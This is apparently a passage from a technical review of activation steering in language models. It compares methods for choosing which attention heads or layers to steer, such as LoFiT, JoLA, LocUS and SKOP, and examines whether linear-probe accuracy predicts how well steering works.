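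Despite the narrow spread, the choice of heads may matter more for mean-difference steering, where the vector has to come from the head's own activations. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) used such vectors to improve the mathematical accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing heads by their predicted effect on the output scores. Steering eight chosen heads raised accuracy by 4.2 points, while steering eight random heads from the same part of the model raised it by only 0.3.

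### Different heads for different tasks

The heads LoFiT chooses are at least partly specific to the task. Yin and colleagues also trained offsets for each task on heads that LoFiT had chosen for a different task. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, these heads did consistently worse than the task's own heads in all three models. The gap on TruthfulQA reached 10 points, and on Llama 2 13B heads from another task were sometimes worse than random ones. On CLUTRR, they worked about as well as the task's own heads.

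LoFiT chose nearly the same heads when it was run twice on the same task with different random seeds, but the sets it chose for different tasks shared less than a third of their heads. In each model, the heads for a task were concentrated in a few neighbouring layers. The choice of layer may not fully explain why the chosen heads work, because Yin and colleagues found that sampling heads at random worked worse when they favoured important layers than when they sampled uniformly.

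The training objective could explain some of the difference in heads between tasks, since TruthfulQA used preference optimisation and the other tasks used cross-entropy. But the heads chosen for MQuAKE and CLUTRR also differed, and both of those tasks used cross-entropy. The results are compatible with the successful transfer from TruthfulQA that Zhan and colleagues reported for REAL, because heads chosen for another task can work better than no steering but worse than heads chosen for the task itself.

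### Costs and objections

LoFiT needs more computation and more tuning than a linear ranking. Its first stage backpropagates gradients through the model for five passes over the training data. For Llama 2 7B, this stage trains 131,072 scaling factors that the final model doesn't use. Yin and colleagues chose the penalty $\lambda$ and the learning rate separately for each model and task, with values that differed by up to a factor of ten. The researcher also has to choose the number of heads, and on the two reasoning tasks accuracy kept rising until 10 to 20 percent of all heads were used.

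A more basic objection is that a high score shows only that rescaling a head lowers the training loss. On a task graded by exact match, a head could help by putting the answer in the expected form, without improving the reasoning. Yin and colleagues converted some trained offsets into the words they most directly promote. Offsets for CLUTRR promoted words such as "cousin" and "uncle", and offsets for TruthfulQA promoted "except" and "rarely". They interpret these words as task-related concepts, but the words could also reflect how correct answers are phrased. Namjoo and colleagues had found that wording alone can identify true answers on TruthfulQA fairly well. Training on the output doesn't avoid surface cues, because the correct answers used for training contain them too.

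Zhan and colleagues object that LoFiT's head selection "may lack robustness and generalizability", though they did not measure how stable its ranking is. Using REAL's heads with LoFiT's kind of vector improved the results only slightly. The agreement between random seeds is some evidence of stability, but a stronger test would also change the training questions. On generalisation, training Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA with LoFiT did not lower its scores on three other question-answering benchmarks, whereas ITI lowered their average by about 3 points. That result is for the whole method, not only the ranking.

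*Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) reports less favourable results for LoFiT. With 200 training examples per task, LoFiT lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 40.0 to 27.8 percent. However, the lower figure is an average over five hyperparameter settings, because the researchers considered it impractical to tune every baseline on each of their 26 tasks. The drop is therefore better evidence that LoFiT is sensitive to its settings than that a well-tuned version would fail.

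### Learning the choice and the edit together

Lai and colleagues also criticise LoFiT for choosing heads by scaling and then training only offsets, the mismatch that the exclusive-or head illustrates. Their own method, JoLA, trains both kinds of edit and the choice of heads at the same time:

$$\hat h_t = (1 + g_m\,m)\odot h_t + g_v\,v.$$

Each head has its own scaling vector $m$, offset $v$ and two gates, $g_m$ and $g_v$, with values between 0 and 1. During training, the gates are random variables that can equal exactly 0, which switches off the corresponding edit. The loss includes a penalty proportional to the sum of each gate's probability of being nonzero. Unlike LoFiT's penalty, this one depends on how likely each edit is to be active, not on the size of its vector.

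After training, JoLA sets each gate to its average value and can drop edits whose gates are close to zero. The gates thus serve as the heads' scores, and the researcher chooses the strength of the penalty instead of the number of heads. On MMLU-Pro, JoLA raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy to 47.0 percent. For a model of this size, training on 200 examples took less than two hours on one GPU for most tasks.

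JoLA's gates did better than three selection methods adapted from pruning, which removes parts a model can do without. Lai and colleagues did not compare the gates with a linear-probe ranking, so it's unclear whether JoLA finds useful heads that linear probes miss.

### Choosing heads by the words they write

LocUS, a method from *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026), makes that comparison without gradient training. It uses the unembedding matrix, which contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. When a component adds to the residual stream along a token's direction, it directly makes that token more likely.

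LocUS first finds about 140 words whose frequencies differ most between texts with and without a property such as toxicity. For each head, an algorithm then picks up to 50 of the corresponding directions, one at a time, to reconstruct the head's outputs as closely as possible. The score is the share of the outputs that the reconstruction explains:

$$e = 1 - \frac{\lVert Y - UC\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

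Here $Y$ contains the head's outputs over many examples, $U$ the chosen directions and $C$ the fitted coefficients. LocUS keeps heads whose score is more than two standard deviations above the model's average, which gave 32 to 49 heads in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score doesn't involve separating two classes of activations, so it doesn't require them to be linearly separable.

Tallini and colleagues tested three models on reducing toxicity, turning positive film reviews negative and reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. With equal numbers of heads, LocUS changed the behaviour more than ITI did in eight of the nine cases. The exception was sycophancy in Llama 8B, which none of the methods reduced appreciably. ITI made two of the three models more toxic. They explain that a probe ranks heads by how well they detect a property, whereas LocUS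 ranks them by how strongly they write it. Many heads had high probe accuracy, but only a few had high LocUS scores.

The full method also restricts the steering vector to directions associated with the property words, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing different heads. A version with ordinary mean-difference vectors comes closer to doing so, and it beat ITI in seven of the nine cases. In Mistral 7B, it reduced the share of toxic replies from 23.7 to 0.3 percent, while ITI reduced it to 10.2 percent. But it also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 7.2 to 13.0, compared with 8.1 for ITI. The two methods used different ranges of steering strength, so part of the advantage may come from stronger steering.

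LocUS can also miss heads that affect the answer only through later layers, because it considers only the words a head promotes directly. Tallini and colleagues note that the method works only when a property shows up in the choice of words. They did not test it on truthfulness, where the distinguishing words might mostly be negations and hedges.

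## Tests of whether probe accuracy predicts the effect of steering

Ranking heads by probe accuracy can miss useful heads and favour ones that are easy to read but have little effect on the output. Two earlier results hinted at this problem but didn't settle it. In the original method, steering along the probe's own weights achieved much less than steering with the mean-difference vector. In LoFiT's comparison, heads with accurate linear probes did nearly as well as the heads LoFiT selected, but trained offsets may make up for a poor choice of heads. A more direct test is to score many sites, steer them and check whether the scores predict the effects. Several studies from 2026 did versions of this, some on attention heads and others on whole layers.

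### Heads that classify well and heads that move attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, compared two ways of choosing heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They steered each head's queries, not its output as ITI does, so the push changes which tokens the head reads from. If we add $\lambda r$ to the query, the gap between the attention scores of tokens $j$ and $j'$ changes by

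$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{128}}\; r\cdot(k_j-k_{j'}),$$

where $k_j$ and $k_{j'}$ are the tokens' keys. Only these gaps matter, because the softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score. If $r$ is at a right angle to all the differences between keys, steering changes nothing. A probe could therefore classify a head's queries perfectly even though steering them along $r$ had no effect.

One ranking used discriminative power, meaning how accurately the mean-difference vector classifies examples. (This is the score from DISCO, not logistic regression.) The other ranking estimated how much steering would disturb the head's attention. For each head, Luo and colleagues found the few tokens that receive 80 percent of its attention on ordinary tasks, which they call focus tokens. The score is

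$$R=\frac{r^{\top}\Sigma\, r}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the average of $(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^{\top}$ over pairs of a focus token $a$ and another token $b$. A high $R$ means that a push of a given length greatly changes the gap between the tokens the head normally attends to and the rest.

On TruthfulQA, steering the heads with the highest $R$ improved the answers more than steering the same number of discriminative heads. It also reduced the model's accuracy on commonsense and mathematics questions more, so Luo and colleagues call the high-$R$ heads "risk heads".

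A second experiment fixed the steering strength and measured how much of the benefit and harm came from the risk heads. It compared the risk heads with all the other heads, not with the discriminative ones.

| Heads steered | TruthfulQA, true and informative (%) | Commonsense and mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| 20 percent with the highest $R$ | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| Remaining 80 percent | 58.2 | 56.6 |
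| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |

The risk heads each contributed, on average, nearly three times as much to the TruthfulQA gain as the other heads and about seven times as much to the loss of general ability. Ranking heads only by the size of their effect would therefore select many of the most harmful ones.

The harm also depends on the vector, and removing part of the vector can avoid most of the harm while keeping most of the benefit. Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, removes the part of $r$ that lies along the main differences between focus tokens and other tokens. When they steered only the risk heads, the remaining part raised TruthfulQA by 7.4 points and lowered general ability by 6.0, compared with 8.4 and 29.1 for the full vector.

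This comparison shows that a score based on what the next computation does with a vector can find stronger steering sites than a score based on classification. It doesn't show that ITI's ranking picks weak heads. ITI changes the steered head's output directly and leaves its attention weights alone, so $R$ doesn't measure what ITI does to that head. Even for query steering, $R$ is an incomplete measure of effect, because moving attention between tokens with similar value vectors barely changes the head's output.

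### Selected heads against random heads

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, ran a test in which neither selected nor random heads helped. They trained a transformer with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target by combining some of six given numbers with arithmetic. The model writes out each step and marks where it abandons an attempt and goes back. It solved 71 percent of the puzzles.

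Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 near the end of the written solution. The researchers then steered attention heads with probe weights, with mean-difference vectors and with vectors trained to make a correct answer more likely. In the main comparison, they tested each setting on 256 puzzles, and none corrected more than five answers. One mean-difference setting corrected five answers but made four correct ones wrong, while steering all 22 heads with probe weights corrected three and made seven wrong. The mean-difference result is a net gain of 0.4 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.2, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with one as large as that reported on TruthfulQA.

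In a further test, Nwadike and colleagues steered either random heads or heads chosen by how well the mean-difference direction separated correct from incorrect solutions. They varied the number of heads, tuned the steering strength for each set, and used 512 puzzles per setting. Neither choice of heads reliably improved performance, and the selected heads did not consistently outperform the random ones.

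This is good evidence that a readable property may not be steerable, but weak evidence about whether ranking heads by probe accuracy matches ranking them by steering effect. To compare the two rankings, we need an intervention that works on at least some heads, and here even the vectors trained for steering failed. The property itself may be hard to steer with a constant vector, because each puzzle needs different arithmetic and the vector contains no information about which numbers to combine. A probe might also predict success partly by recognising easy puzzles, but pushing an activation towards "easy" wouldn't make a hard puzzle easier.

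### Best layer to read, best layer to steer

Tests on whole layers are only indirect evidence about heads. The residual stream carries information forward, so neighbouring layers contain much the same information and differ mainly in how much computation follows them. Heads in the same layer are followed by the same amount of computation but differ in what they write to the residual stream. Still, tests on layers allow a clear comparison of how probe accuracy and steering effect vary across layers.

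In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) compared probe accuracy with the effect of steering in speech recognition models. They trained linear probes to detect a speaker's recorded sex, age or accent at every layer. They then pushed the models' activations for speakers from a group with more transcription errors towards the average for a group with fewer.

The rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering benefit varied widely. It was 0.004 for sex in the speech model Whisper and 0.64 for age in HuBERT, another speech model. With probe weights as the steering vector, the correlations were −0.29 for sex in Whisper and 0.51 for age in HuBERT, though the HuBERT result came from a different set of recordings.

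Some of this variation may come from noise in the measured benefits. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, so steering had little to correct. HuBERT's rates for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9 points. If the benefits in Whisper were mostly noise, no score could have predicted them. In all 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues chose for a follow-up, steering reduced the error rate by less than 0.7 points.

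In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied three omni-modal models, which process text, sound and images in one residual stream. For Qwen2.5-Omni, they measured how well emotion probes trained on sound or images transferred to text. They steered one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to measure the emotion in the text the model wrote.

| Model | Label | Best layer to read | Best layer to steer | Correlation across layers |
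|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Sex | 9 | 23 | 0.004 |
| HuBERT | Age | 13 | 12 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Emotion | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Emotion | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | Emotion | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The best layers for probing and steering were 7 to 10 layers apart in the omni-modal models, but probe accuracy still partly predicted the effect of steering. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a correlation below 0.30 or a gap of at least five layers as a dissociation. All three correlations in the table exceed 0.30, so only the gaps support their claim of a dissociation.

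The gap between the layer where probe accuracy peaks and the layer where steering works best can be misleading when one of the two curves is nearly flat. On Qwen2.5-Omni, steering worked best at layer 20, where the probe had already reached 95 percent of its peak accuracy. Choosing the earliest layer with near-peak accuracy would therefore have identified the best layer for steering. On MiniCPM-o, steering four layers together had no clear effect, so its best steering layer is uncertain too.

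Wang and colleagues also report that steering at the right layers is about 26 times as effective as steering at the best layer for probing. On Qwen2.5-Omni, steering four layers raised the measured probability of joy by 0.55, while steering only layer 27, the best layer for probing, raised it by 0.02. This comparison changes both the number of layers and their position. Steering only layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Both ratios are imprecise because the confidence interval for the effect at layer 27 runs from −0.08 to 0.13.

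### A predictor from the model's own output matrix

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) replaced the trained probe with the model's unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score and which LocUS also uses. Billa applied the model's usual final normalisation and then this matrix to an earlier layer's activation, and recorded how often the correct next token got the highest score. The prompts have single-token answers, as in "Paris is the capital of".

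Billa made a steering vector by picking one answer, such as "November" for prompts that continue a sequence, and subtracting the average activation on other prompts from the average on prompts with that answer. The effect of steering is the increase in the answer's probability when this vector is added to the activations on the other prompts. The table gives this effect in Gemma 2 2B at the layer each rule selects.

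| Prompts | Best layer | Output matrix | Logistic regression | Always the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.034 | 0.066 |

The output matrix identified the best layer in all three cases, once Billa excluded the final layer, where the measure behaves oddly. Logistic regression did almost as well on arithmetic but failed on sequences. But always steering the second-to-last layer also worked well, so much of the output matrix's advantage in choosing a layer may come from favouring late layers.

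The comparison may also be unfair to logistic regression. Billa reports that the probe's accuracy exceeded 93 percent at every layer and attributes this to the large number of dimensions, 2,304. The accuracy was cross-validated, so simple overfitting doesn't explain it, but unbalanced classes may. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November". If the probe had to distinguish these from the rest, always answering "no" would have been right 97.7 percent of the time. Accuracy would then be a poor measure of which layer represents the answer best, and AUC might have ranked the layers better.

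The output matrix is more useful for predicting which concepts can be steered at all. Across two dozen concepts with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, the rank correlation between the measure's peak and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. When Billa kept only concepts whose measure exceeded 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma 2 2B but stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models.

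Ordinary separability can also predict steering well. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, Billa measured how well a refusal direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and found a correlation of 0.945 between this separability and the effect of steering across the layers tested. Separability ranged from 65 percent at the first layer to 100 percent at layer 13, a wider range than the accuracies above 93 percent in Gemma. Separability and the effect of steering both increased with depth, so depth may account for some of the correlation.

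The output matrix should be informative, as in LocUS, because a steering vector along a token's direction makes that token more likely. Steering at earlier layers still has this direct effect, although later layers may also respond to the vector. The method is harder to apply to truthfulness because no single token makes an answer true.

### Why reading and steering come apart

A probe can detect information that has little effect on the model's task performance. Bourrel and colleagues steered Whisper's activations for speakers of one sex towards the other, and the share that a probe at the next layer assigned to the target sex rose from 5.5 to 99.9 percent. The share was still 96.5 percent at the encoder's final layer, but transcription accuracy barely changed, with the word error rate falling by only 0.24 percentage points.

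In other cases, later layers undo the change. Steering Wav2Vec2, a third speech model, from male towards female at layer 4 raised the share classified as female at the next layer from 8.1 to 99.9 percent. A probe there would have suggested that the steering worked, but by the final layer the share was 40.6 percent with steering and 39.7 percent without. The error rate rose slightly, from 36.76 to 36.88 percent.

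Steering can also be applied at too late a layer. Wang and colleagues applied the output matrix to the activations at each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni to see when a word for the target emotion became a likely next token. The word typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23, a few layers after the best layer for steering. By layer 27, where the probe was most accurate, the next token was largely determined. Layer 27 is the last layer, counting from zero, so no later layer could turn the added emotion into suitable words.

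Wang and colleagues turned this account into a formula, in which the steering effect grows with probe accuracy above a threshold and with the number of layers left:

$$\text{effect}(L)\;\propto\;\max(0,\ \text{accuracy}(L)-\theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max}-L-\tau).$$

They fitted $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model. The formula gave the correct best layer for Qwen2.5-Omni but was off by one layer for Phi-4 and by nine for MiniCPM-o. Because the formula has two adjustable parameters to match one peak per model, the results for Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4 only weakly support the explanation.

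Billa's results also limit it, because steering in that study worked best in the last few layers, after the answer could be decoded with the output matrix. The two studies measured different things, however. A late vector can directly raise the probability of one fixed answer, but an emotional tone has to be expressed in many different words. An earlier vector may work better for tone because later layers can adapt it to the context. If so, the best depth for steering depends on the behaviour, and neither study's rule should be expected to hold for all behaviours.

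### When almost anything is readable

Probe accuracy is least informative when a representation is so varied that a linear probe can recover almost any property of the input. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, linear probes could recover both input variables even from untrained networks. This is possible because each unit computes a different nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate most smooth targets.

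To distinguish this from a representation organised around the variables, they reversed the prediction. Instead of predicting the variables $z$ from the activation $h$, they predicted the whole activation from the variables and measured the share of its variance that a linear map explains:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-Wz-\mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathbb{E}h\rVert^2}.$$

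The share was about 0.2 in wide random networks, 0.78 in networks 1,024 units wide that had learned to report the variables, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect in all three cases.

The real models in the study were vision models, not language models. Linear probes on DINOv3, a pretrained image model, explained 88 percent of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Probes on an untrained copy explained 33 percent, or 66 percent when better tuned. The positions, in turn, linearly explained 18 percent of the variance in the pretrained model's activations and 2 percent in the untrained model's. Pretraining had therefore added real structure, but positions still did not linearly explain most of the variance in activations. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the variance in position that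 probes explained rose from 85.5 to 91.4 percent, while the variance in activations that positions explained fell from 25.7 to 16.9 percent.

For a yes-or-no label, the reverse test has a direct link to steering. The best prediction of an activation from its label is the average for that class. With equally common classes, the share explained is

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}}=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2/4}{\text{total variance of }h},$$

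where $v$ is the mean-difference vector. The test therefore measures how large the usual steering vector is compared with the head's overall variation.

Steering can work even when the reverse share is small. On the head from the t-SNE example, with one informative coordinate and 127 unrelated ones, a linear probe is perfect but the reverse share is only 1/128. Adding $v$ could still change the answer completely if later layers use the informative coordinate, and would do nothing if they don't, but the reverse share is the same in both cases. Kutluozen and colleagues did no steering experiments, but they predict that directions from representations that fail their tests will steer well on familiar inputs and less reliably on new combinations.

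### What nonlinear probes inherit

A nonlinear probe does not solve any of these problems, because it also measures only what can be read from a head. If the family of nonlinear probes includes every linear probe and there is enough data, the best nonlinear probe is at least as accurate on every head as the best linear one. A head that scores highly because it carries information the model does not use will still score highly, and a nonlinear probe may also pick up other unused information.

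Billa's study shows how this could lead researchers to choose the wrong layer. It used a small neural network to correct each layer's activation before applying the output matrix. On sequence prompts, this correction recovered the right token more than half the time from layer 1 onwards and 91 percent of the time at layer 5. Without the correction, accuracy stayed below 10 percent until layer 19, and steering at layer 13 had no measurable effect. The output matrix alone recovered the right token 15 layers later than the corrected version for geography and 10 layers later for arithmetic. For analogies, and for word changes such as opposites, the correction did not recover the token any earlier.

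Billa interprets the delay as a sign that the early layers encode the answer nonlinearly. It could also mean that the network learned to work out the answer from information about the prompt. Either way, someone choosing layers by the network's accuracy could have picked ones where steering did nothing.

Heads that only a nonlinear probe can read also have no mean-difference vector to steer with. NL-ITI and REAL still improved truthfulness by using nonlinear scores to choose heads. But they steered the chosen heads together, so their results don't show whether steering a higher-scoring head has a larger effect.

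Testing whether probe accuracy predicts the effect of steering would require steering each head separately, by the same number of standard deviations, and correlating the effects with both linear and nonlinear probe scores. The change in the probability of the correct answer would be a better measure of the effect than MC1, because steering one head may shift many probabilities slightly without changing which answer ranks first. The test should also measure the loss of general ability, since Luo and colleagues found that the heads with the strongest effect on truthfulness could also be the most damaging to steer.
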